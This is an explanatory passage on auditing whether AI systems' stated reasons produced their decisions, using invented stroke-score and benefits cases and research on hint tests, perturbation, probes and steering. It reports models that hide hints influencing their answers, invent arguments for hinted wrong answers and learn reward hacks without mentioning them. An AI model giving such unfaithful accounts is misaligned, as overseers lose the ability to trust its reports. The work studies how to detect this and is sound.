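The solver derives one point from these formulas and the patient's age, 72. If the model's reasoning gives two points, the solver reports a contradiction. It performs every step and gives the same result every time.

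The weak point is the translation into formulas. Suppose someone types "age > 75" instead of "age ≥ 75". A patient aged exactly 75 is then covered by neither age rule and gets no points for age. The solver won't report an error, because the formulas don't contradict each other. It could find the mistake if the auditor used it to check whether anyone aged 65 or over gets no points for age, but the auditor has to think of running that check. Some claims can't be translated at all, including those that depend on vague legal terms such as "reasonable".

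Somov and colleagues have some evidence on how well language models translate statements into database queries. In their task with tables, each of twelve models wrote a query for a statement and then gave its own verdict on the statement. The verdict agreed with the query's result in about 29% of cases on average, and in 66% for the largest model. When the two disagreed, either the query misrepresented the statement or the model didn't follow the query. In both cases, an auditor who checked only the query would have learned little about the verdict.

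### Systems built to be checked

A hospital can instead choose a system whose decisions are easier to check than free text, such as a rule engine that gets its inputs from a language model. The model reads the woman's notes and fills in a form with her age, her sex and a yes or no for each condition, and an ordinary program adds up the points. MYCIN worked similarly, except that the doctor answered the questions. If the doctor corrects an entry, the program recalculates the score. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the entry for hypertension can still be wrong, so the doctor has to compare it with the notes.

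Many systems have a language model fill in a structured form and then write the final answer. Somov and colleagues tested whether the answer follows from the form. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the form into the answer, so each edit to the form has one correct result. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, each worth some points, and totals the points. The other tasks are fact-checking with yes-or-no questions, testing statements with a database query and tracing a computer program line by line.

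The researchers first recorded whether the model's answer matched its own list. Then they edited the list, kept the student's answer the same and asked the model for a new total. In the stroke case, the equivalent would be changing hypertension to "no" and checking whether the score falls from 4 to 3.

The answer often didn't follow the edit. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the model was consistent fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points when it had to be consistent after the edit as well as before. The drop was smaller on the database task, mainly because the models were so often inconsistent before the edit. Bigger models did better at adding up marks but not at tracing programs. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, gave an output that matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but stayed consistent after the edit in only 16%. It could probably work out the output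 from the program itself, so it had little need of the trace.

A model that sticks to the chart when someone edits a list to contradict it may be showing good sense. But Somov and colleagues also replaced wrong lists with correct ones, and the models generally followed those corrections less often than they followed edits that introduced errors. Part of this difference may come from the choice of cases, because corrections were possible only where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases are probably harder. Even so, a doctor who corrects an item on the form may find that the recommendation doesn't change.

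Telling the models more firmly to follow the list helped little and sometimes made things worse. Training them to follow edits worked better on some tasks. Having the model pass the list to a program that computed the answer worked best, bringing most of the gaps below 3 points. This result is almost guaranteed, since the model only has to copy the list correctly, and the program doesn't make the list more accurate. In the chemistry task, the models gave the right mark in 28% of cases when they filled in the list first and in 27% when they didn't. The experiments left out hosted commercial models, and the researchers turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so the gaps may differ in the products hospitals buy.

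A decision tree fixes the route from the case to the answer. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, build trees in which each branching point is a yes-or-no question that a language model answers about a text. To diagnose tuberculosis from a patient's description, the tree might ask whether the patient is coughing up blood and then choose the next question according to the answer. The software finds the questions like this:

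1. It starts with a deliberately uninformative question, and the language model sorts the training cases into "yes" and "no".
2. It measures how mixed each group is with the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of cases in class $k$. A group with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients scores 0.5, and a group of only one kind scores 0.
3. A language model compares the correctly and wrongly sorted cases and suggests a better question.
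4. After 10 or 20 rounds, the software keeps the question that left the least mixed groups, and repeats the process inside each group.

On the tuberculosis task, the trees averaged 72.8% accuracy across four language models and reached 82.3% with the best, GPT-4.1 mini. The same four models averaged 62.3% when asked to reason step by step, so the tree structure didn't reduce accuracy in this case. An older method that uses no language model scored 80.2%, but no doctor could check its rules, which are thresholds on word statistics, such as a value of at most 0.238 for "nasal".

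ACT gives the doctor about three questions and answers per patient, and the doctor can dispute any of them. The answers determine the diagnosis, so the path through the tree is faithful, which free text may not be. However, Grari and colleagues acknowledge that each "yes" or "no" still comes from a language model that may have misread the text. The questions are also the ones that best separated the training cases, which doesn't guarantee that they are medically sound. The trees picked up five symptoms that medical sources list for tuberculosis, including fever and weight loss, but missed four others, including chest pain and increased sweating.

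In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that an AI system return each answer with evidence that others can check without trusting the system. In their clearest example, a language model stated that $N = 474{,}397{,}531$ is prime and supplied a number $a$ as evidence. Anyone can confirm the claim by checking that $a^{N-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $N$, and that $a^{(N-1)/p}$ does not for any prime $p$ that divides $N-1$. Since $N - 1 = 2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 251^3$, this takes only five calculations, and it doesn't matter how the model found $a$. The model then wrote a formal proof, which the proof-checking program Lean verified.

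Their legal example shows how much weaker the evidence is outside mathematics. The case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, concerned whether a woman could sue a hotel over its website when she never meant to stay there. A language model read 164 pages of briefs and produced a map of 40 arguments, with 52 links where one argument attacks another and 40 where one supports another. It also wrote a program to check the map. The program confirms that every link joins two arguments in the map, but it can't check whether either argument is legally sound. The model's output included a note that this needs an expert.

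Even the program needs checking, because it prints that the arguments are in a consistent order in time without comparing any dates, and would print this for any map. The model also classified the case as close because 19 arguments favoured one side and 21 the other, but those totals are just the number of arguments it had extracted from each side's briefs. Bowers and Ludäscher present the work as a vision, report no measured accuracy, and invite readers to inspect the code.

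### What checking costs

Each of these methods covers only part of the decision it is meant to support. The stroke score has eight rules, and none accounts for the woman's risk of bleeding or her wishes. Even MYCIN's several hundred rules covered only one area of medicine. ACT so far handles only questions with two possible answers. To check more of a decision by program, a hospital needs someone to write more of it down as rules, and a person still has to make the remaining judgements.

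That person's time is the main expense. Huang and colleagues estimate 1 to 5 cents for a program to check one piece of reasoning and $0.50 to $2 for a human review. At that rate, one reviewer for each of nine steps would cost $4.50 to $18 per decision, and specialist doctors would probably charge more. Huang and colleagues also allow up to 24 hours for an audit that includes people, which is too slow for most decisions on a ward. A hospital might have people check a sample of cases, plus any the automatic checks flag.

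Training an automatic grader also takes expert labour. The 86 doctors who worked with Zheng and colleagues reviewed almost 15,000 cases, and a second doctor checked nearly every one. The grader trained on this reviewed data caught 6.55 percentage points more of the wrong steps than one trained on unreviewed data, and false alarms on correct solutions fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. Graders trained on mathematics were no substitute, because they missed most of the clinical errors.

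Rules also need to be kept up to date. If a hospital adopts the 2024 European guidelines but doesn't update its program, the program will keep adding a point for every woman, even though its arithmetic is correct.

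## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model's written reasoning can be sound at every step and still have no effect on the answer. To find out whether a reason mattered, an auditor has to change something and run the model again.

The following case is invented. A benefits office uses a language model to draft decisions on unemployment benefit. The model reads one claimant's file, recommends refusing her payment for March and gives five reasons:

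1. She missed an interview with her adviser on 3 March.
2. The office had sent her a letter with the date.
3. The office had also sent her a text message with the date.
4. She had missed another interview the year before.
5. She lives ten minutes from the office.

The file also contains a note in which a caseworker recommends refusal. None of the five reasons mentions it.

### Changing the file or the reasoning

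The simplest perturbation test removes a cited fact:

1. The auditor runs the unchanged file, say, 20 times and counts the decisions.
2. They delete the fact everywhere it occurs. The missed interview may be in the adviser's diary, a later letter and the summary at the top of the file.
3. They run the edited file 20 times with the same model version and settings, and compare the counts.
4. As a control, they delete something irrelevant, such as an old phone number, and run that file too. This shows how much the decision varies when the edit shouldn't matter.

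If the auditor deletes a fact, the model may fill the gap. With no entry for 3 March, it might assume that the claimant stayed away, or refuse because the file looks incomplete. The auditor can avoid this by reversing the fact, so that the file shows she attended. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a similar test. Researchers write a second version of the prompt, changing the factors that the model's reasoning presented as decisive. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model's answers to both versions match what the reasoning implies. Here it implies that the claimant would have been paid if she had attended.

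Removing and reversing cited facts can't reveal the effect of the caseworker's note, because the model didn't cite it. For that the auditor can delete the note, or run a hint test over many files:

1. Collect files for which the model usually recommends payment.
2. Add a note recommending refusal, and change nothing else.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to refusal.
4. Read the written reasoning in those cases and count how many mention the note.

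The result is the share of switched cases in which the reasoning mentions the note. If the model switches in only 3 of 200 files, the result is based on three cases, so the test provides little information about a model that mostly ignores notes. Some switches also happen by chance, and a second set of files, with a note that recommends nothing, shows roughly how many.

The auditor can also leave the file unchanged and edit the written reasoning before the model answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried four ways of doing this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

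| Test | What happens to the written reasoning | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The auditor cuts it off after each sentence and asks for the answer | Whether the model had settled on the answer before it finished writing |
| Adding mistakes | The auditor swaps one sentence for a wrong version and lets the model continue from there | Whether the model uses what it has written |
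| Filler tokens | The auditor replaces all of it with dots | Whether the model benefits only from having more tokens to compute with |
| Paraphrasing | The auditor rewords the beginning and lets the model continue | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |

These tests need the model's full working text, so an auditor usually has to run them on an open-weight model.

Tests that change the file and tests that change the reasoning can give different results. A model might settle on refusal as soon as it reads about the missed interview in the file, then write out its reasons. Cutting the reasoning short would change nothing, but deleting the interview from the file would change the decision. The stated reason would be accurate even though the model wrote it after deciding. Lanham and colleagues also write that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. The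 tests on the file matter more to the claimant, because she wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation, and together these tests address three of them. Each step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning and not on something like an ulterior motive. The explanation must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes. The fourth condition is soundness, which the auditor checks against sources and rules.

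### Reasons that can replace each other

A simple way to score the removal test is to count how many of the cited reasons change the answer when the auditor removes them one at a time. Let $f(x)$ be the decision the model gives most often for file $x$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the file without cited reason $i$. With $n$ cited reasons, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_{-i}) \neq f(x)\right],$$

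where the bracket counts as 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. In the invented case, the auditor gets these results.

| What the auditor removes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse |
| The missed interview | Pay |
| The letter | Refuse |
| The text message | Refuse |
| Last year's missed interview | Refuse |
| The distance to the office | Refuse |
| The letter and the text message together | Pay |

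Only one of the five single removals changes the decision, so $S = 1/5 = 0.20$. Removing one reason at a time understates how faithful the explanation is, because the last row shows that the letter and the text message also mattered. The model refuses if the claimant missed the interview and knew about it, and either message is enough to show that she knew. That part of the decision is overdetermined, so removing only one of the messages doesn't change the decision.

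A better score is the share of reasons that belong to at least one minimal set, meaning a set where removing all the reasons changes the decision but removing only some of them does not. Here the minimal sets are the missed interview alone, and the letter with the text message, so three of the five reasons count and the score is 0.60. Without the requirement that sets be minimal, the distance would also count, because removing it together with the missed interview changes the decision, even though the distance contributes nothing to the change.

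Testing every combination of reasons soon takes too many runs to be practical. Five reasons have 31 combinations, which at 20 runs each comes to 620 runs. Ten reasons have 1,023 combinations and would need 20,460 runs. An auditor can avoid most of these runs by reading the reasons and testing together only the ones that seem to prove the same point.

The relevance condition set by Barez and colleagues has the same problem if an auditor applies it one step at a time. If the auditor reverses only the letter, so that the file records that the office never sent it, the refusal still stands because of the text message, and the letter looks irrelevant. The text message also looks irrelevant when the auditor reverses only that.

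Models can also have more than one internal route to an answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. It still answers 12 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, perhaps because it has memorised the fact. Research on the "Hydra Effect" has found that when one internal route is blocked, another can take over.

Removing a reason can also make it look more important than it was. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write itself. If the answer then changes, the strange text may be the cause rather than the missing step, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which. Edited case files have a milder version of this problem, so the auditor should also delete the old phone number.

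Even a perfect score would cover only the reasons the model cited. If the model refuses only when a file contains both a missed interview and a caseworker's note, but cites only the interview, deleting the interview changes the decision and the interview counts in full. The formula leaves out the note, which was just as necessary.

### How many runs and how many cases

The table above treats the model as if it always gave the same decision for the same file. Real models vary. Suppose the unchanged file leads to payment in 1 of 20 runs, and the file without the letter leads to payment in 6 of 20. The letter seems to matter, but there were only seven payments in 40 runs, and some of the difference could be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if deleting the letter had no effect:

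$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{6}\binom{20}{1} + \binom{20}{7}\binom{20}{0}}{\binom{40}{7}} \approx 0.09.$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so it also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction. Researchers usually want $p$ below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so 20 runs of each file aren't enough here. If the auditor doubled the runs and found the same rates, 2 in 40 against 12 in 40, $p$ would fall to about 0.006.

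This example also shows a weakness in the score $S$. The model still refuses in 14 of 20 runs without the letter, so its usual decision hasn't changed and the letter scores 0. It is more informative to report that the share of runs ending in payment rose from 5% to 30%.

Testing several reasons increases the risk of a false alarm. If none of the five reasons mattered and the auditor tested each one separately at a 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one would seem to matter could be as high as $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$. It helps to choose the most important comparisons before running any tests.

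The number of cases matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the auditor takes 60 decisions at random, tests each one properly and never finds an unmentioned note that changed the outcome. If such failures actually occurred in 5% of decisions, the chance of finding none in 60 would be

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can only rule out failure rates above about 4.9%. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year could therefore still have up to about 490 failures a year. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor would need 299 cases without a failure.

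A random sample can also miss the cases that matter most. If only 5% of files contain a caseworker's note, 60 random files will include about three of them. The auditor should take an extra sample of files with notes and report its results separately.

### What happened when researchers cut the text

Lanham and colleagues ran their four tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, typically about four sentences long. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers then had a language model change 24% to 20% in the reasoning, and the original model carried on from there to 6%, so it had clearly used the altered sentence. Since 6%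 wasn't one of the options, it chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% was slightly closer.)

How much the model used its reasoning depended heavily on the task. The last two columns of this table give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
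|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model got 96% of the easy science questions right without writing any reasoning, so reasoning could raise its accuracy only slightly. More surprisingly, reasoning barely improved accuracy on the logic questions, yet cutting it changed the answer fairly often. A rise in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses its reasoning.

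Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't using the extra tokens for helpful hidden computation. But Barez and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens helped models solve new problems, particularly after special training. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the wording. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. One likely explanation is that a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning.

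Researchers still use all four tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, applies them across languages and reports that faithfulness is higher in languages with fewer resources. But measures based on deleting the reasoning can mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which an outside criterion had already shown to be more faithful. Removing the reasoning should have shifted the probabilities of the answers more in that model, but it shifted them less. The paper concludes that the size of this shift is an unreliable measure on its own.

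In the benefits office's easy cases, cutting the model's written reasoning will probably change few answers. If the rule is that a missed interview means no payment, a good model can apply it without writing out any steps. An unchanged answer wouldn't show that the stated reasons are false, so the auditor would still need to test them by changing the case file.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

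The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). As Barez and colleagues describe one experiment, the researchers reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models argued for it in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

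Those models predate "reasoning models", which developers train to write a long working text before they answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They inserted hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or made-up metadata containing an answer, and measured how often each model mentioned a hint it had used. According to Anthropic, Claude did so 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. One group of hints included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it had found. Claude mentioned the hints in this group 41% of the time and R1 19% of the time.

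Reasoning that omitted the hints was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. The models also tended to mention hints less often when the questions were harder. More training on difficult mathematics and programming problems at first raised the share of hints mentioned, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

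In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it invented an argument for the wrong answer instead. A benefits office could create a similar problem by accident if it rewarded a model only for matching past decisions. If caseworkers' notes predicted those decisions, the model could learn to follow the notes without mentioning them.

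The tests were quizzes, and the models could answer the questions without reasoning in writing. Anthropic acknowledges both limitations and suggests that it may be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons when it has to write them down to solve the task. Deciding a long benefits dispute with conflicting evidence might require written reasoning, but deciding a case about a missed interview probably wouldn't.

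Reasoning models seem to have improved on their predecessors. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that they mention cues in the prompt significantly more often than other models. Barez and colleagues report that R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. R1 still left out an influence on its answer in about two cases out of five.

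Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning isn't a sufficient explanation unless someone tests it. They think a low rate of mentioning hints is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate doesn't guarantee that the other steps mattered or that nothing else is missing. In their survey, 217 papers treated the reasoning as a true account of the computation, 31 of them for safety or deployment. Fourteen of 37 papers on autonomous robots did this, as did 3 of 13 on law and finance (too few to say much). The monthly share of papers doing so did not decline between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

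### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a model's stated reasoning can omit an influence without being unfaithful. They tested this view using hints, and first reproduced the usual result. In three small open-weight models, at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then ran other tests on those cases.

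The filler test counts reasoning as faithful if replacing it with dots changes the answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the reasoning that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60% did. Passing shows that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it disclosed the other influences, so a model can pass the filler test and still fail the hint test.

They also asked whether a model that omits a hint would mention it in another attempt. They sampled 128 answers to each question and kept the $n$ answers that followed the hint. If $c$ of those mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen answers mentions it is

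$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With the professor's hint and $k = 16$, this came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When hidden metadata or black squares marked an option, more attempts hardly raised it. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that the models' explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

That reading is generous, because the formula's value rises with $k$ whenever a model occasionally mentions the hint, for any reason. If every question had the same rate, a model would need to mention the hint in only about 13% of its answers to reach 0.9 in 16 attempts. The difference between kinds of hint is more informative, since it suggests that models treat a person's opinion as worth mentioning but not a formatting trick. But a claimant receives only one explanation, and it doesn't help her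 that the office could have generated fifteen others and found the caseworker's note in one of them.

Their strongest evidence comes from a method called causal mediation analysis, which separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. In the benefits case, let $x$ be the file without the caseworker's note and $x_h$ the file with it. Let $c$ be the reasoning the model writes for $x$, and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes for $x_h$. If $p$ is the probability of refusal, then

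$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The researchers average the direct and indirect effects over many cases. In an invented example, the probability of refusal is 0.20 with neither the note nor the reasoning it led to, 0.30 with only the note added, and 0.70 with only the new reasoning added. The direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.50, so most of the note's influence passes through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the note.

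Zaman and Srivastava found these indirect effects in all three small models with the professor's hint, and in several tests with two larger ones. So in those cases the reasoning helped produce the answer. With the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, the direct effect was usually larger in the small models.

This is only partly reassuring for an audit, though. The note may have led the model to focus on last year's missed interview and overlook the claimant's good record since. An official who reads the reasoning would see steps that influenced the decision, but wouldn't learn why the model chose them. Anthropic also found that models wrote more when they didn't mention the hint, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omission, at least for the models it tested.

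### Deciding what counts as a mention

To score a hint test, someone has to decide whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and for thousands of cases researchers leave this to a program or another language model. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much depends on that choice. He took 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted wrong answer, and scored all of them in three ways:

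- A program that searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found a mention in 74.4% of cases.
- The same program, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases it had missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, said yes in 69.7%.

The gap was widest for hints that could draw a sycophantic answer, such as a professor's suggestion. The combined method counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%. They disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 cases, and Sonnet labelled the reasoning unfaithful in all but two of those.

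In a typical example from Young, a model writes that the professor suggested answer B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The search program finds the mention of the professor and classifies the reasoning as faithful. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the model presents its analysis as independent and doesn't give the professor's suggestion as a reason. Young thinks both readings are defensible. For an audit, the stricter one seems closer to what faithfulness requires. The model had chosen a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably untrue. Still, a reviewer who sees the mention of the professor knows what to remove before rerunning the case.

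The scoring method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. An office that bought the "most faithful" model based on one published score might have chosen a different model if another scoring method had been used.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 94.8% under the combined method and 74.8% under Sonnet, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. The companion paper *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests three reasons for the difference from the earlier figure: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and its judge used a broader definition of a mention. None of the three percentages can be taken on its own as the measure of R1's faithfulness.

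Young had no human labels to show which method was right. Zaman and Srivastava did check their judge, and the result is a warning. It agreed with their own labels in 80% of cases, which sounds acceptable. But only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When mentions are rare, a judge can agree with people most of the time by nearly always answering no. (They repeated two of their tests on cases that didn't contain the words of the hint at all, and their conclusions held.)

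An auditor can address this by reading a sample of cases by hand and using at least two scoring methods. Young recommends publishing the judge's full instructions and reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single figure. Judging all 10,276 cases with Claude Sonnet 4 cost only $48.99.

Buyers of the newest hosted models have less evidence about faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but measure and report them differently. Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports, although it has studied faithfulness in separate research. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 frontier models from outside, which the paper suggests as a possible way to compare developers. Customers can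 run their own hint tests on these models, but usually only on summaries of the working text.

### What a pass and a fail allow an auditor to conclude

If deleting the record of the missed interview reliably turns the refusal into a payment, the auditor may report that the missed interview influenced this decision. The claimant would then have a good case if she could prove that she attended. This result does not justify reporting that the explanation is complete or sound, because the law might excuse a claimant who was in hospital that day, and the model could have ignored that exception and still passed the test.

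A good result on a hint test applies only to hints like the ones the auditor used. A model that mentions every caseworker's note might still treat claimants differently by surname or postcode without mentioning it, so the auditor has to vary those details too. The result also applies only to the model version and instructions tested, so the auditor has to repeat the test after an update from the developer.

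A failed test can support a firmer conclusion than a passed one, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. Suppose the supplier has promised that the model's reasons always include whatever changed the decision. If the reasons don't mention the caseworker's note, but deleting it reliably turns the refusal into a payment, the promise is false, and the office shouldn't use the reasons to predict how the model will treat the next claimant. The refusal may still have been correct. This claimant may have missed the interview without an excuse, and an official who had never seen the note might also have refused.

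Barez and colleagues also distinguish failures by how useful the reasoning remains. Reasoning that hides a bias in the prompt is actively misleading. Reasoning that contains an error the model silently corrected is partly useful, because the answer is still right. Reasoning that omits a shortcut the model took is incomplete but may not be false, and people can still use it after checking it. Barez and colleagues think only measurements inside the model can detect these shortcuts, because the text may be perfectly coherent.

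If removing a reason doesn't change the decision, the auditor can conclude only that the model can reach the same decision without it. Before concluding that the reason had no effect, the auditor should also remove it together with the reasons that could replace it, and check that they ran the model enough times to detect a difference.

When a note turns out to drive decisions, the office can stop showing such notes to the model. It should then reopen the refusals in which the model read one, starting with those where deleting the note changes the decision.

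## What evidence from inside the model can add

Deleting the caseworker's note can show that the note changed the decision, but not when the model reached a refusal or how it used the note to get there. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, each list has 4,096 numbers. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train probes to predict facts from them, change them and observe the output, or trace how they contributed to an answer.

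### Reading a decision from the activations

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from the activations. An auditor at the benefits office could build one like this:

1. They run the language model on several hundred old files and save the activations $x$ at the last token before the written reasoning starts.
2. They sort the files by the decision the model went on to make and average the activations in each group, which gives $\mu_{\text{refuse}}$ and $\mu_{\text{pay}}$.
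3. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{refuse}} - \mu_{\text{pay}}$.
4. For each new file, they measure how closely the activations point in that direction, using the cosine $\cos(x, w)$.

If refusals reliably score higher than payments, information that predicts the decision was present in the activations before the model wrote any reasons. A reader can't learn this from the written reasoning, because a model can write that it is weighing the evidence whether or not the outcome is still open.

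In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built such probes for five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They measured the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. On spotting anachronisms, this chance was at least 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on deduction, so the models were probably still working out those answers as they wrote.

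Much larger models show a similar split. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B with a monitor, a separate language model that tried to identify the answer from the reasoning so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes predicted the final answer long before the monitor could. Stopping the models once a probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it cut token use by 30%, and for DeepSeek-R1 the probe and the monitor improved at almost the same rate.

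But a probe may predict a decision that the model hasn't made yet. If the office refuses nearly everyone who misses an interview, a probe that detects the missed interview will predict refusal. The auditor therefore needs to compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) includes this comparison for a model that chooses between actions. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe did no better than the text-only predictor, with scores below 0.7. By the end, the probe reached 0.976, so the decision seems to have formed late.

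Late readings can mislead because the probe may pick up the words the model has written or is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a small model puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the name about to appear in 96.6% of cases. Another, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right in 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. They couldn't identify which difference was responsible. An auditor who reports that a model "had already decided" should therefore say where they took the reading and what else could explain it.

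*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) is the study closest to the caseworker's note. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran three small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Using only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, they trained probes to separate answers that had switched to the hinted option from answers that would have been the same anyway. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted a switch about as well as GPT-5 nano did from the whole text. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger one reading the same text might match them.

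To train a probe like this, the benefits office would first have to run many files with and without a note, which is the perturbation test it would do anyway. The probe becomes useful later, when it can flag new decisions for a rerun.

A positive reading still wouldn't prove that the model used the note. In two of their three models, Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from the activations more than 86% of the time, and recovery accuracy stayed high even when the model had ignored the hint. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe tests whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

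### Changing the activations

To test use, the auditor has to intervene. The simplest method, called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards payment. The auditor also tries pushes of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance can disrupt a model's output. If only pushes along $w$ change the decision, then that direction influences the decision.

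Cox and colleagues found that pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than random pushes did. The random pushes still often flipped nearly half the answers, as would happen if they had disrupted the model and left it guessing between yes and no. The difference was clearest in the two largest of the five models. In a separate test on a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers.

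The models' explanations of their changed answers are more useful to an auditor. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a search program, and flipped between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. Because the researchers in these experiments caused the changes themselves, they can tell that the reasons in the text are at best incomplete.

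Developers can also use interventions to correct a model. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a model whose diagnosis could change when only the word for the patient's gender was changed, across 16 diseases where gender has no diagnostic value. Steering reduced the inconsistency for hypertension from 53.5% to 38.0%, but a hospital could hardly accept a diagnosis that still depends on an irrelevant word in more than a third of cases.

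### Tracing how an answer came about

With a probe, the auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. An attribution graph starts from the answer and works backwards. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in four stages:

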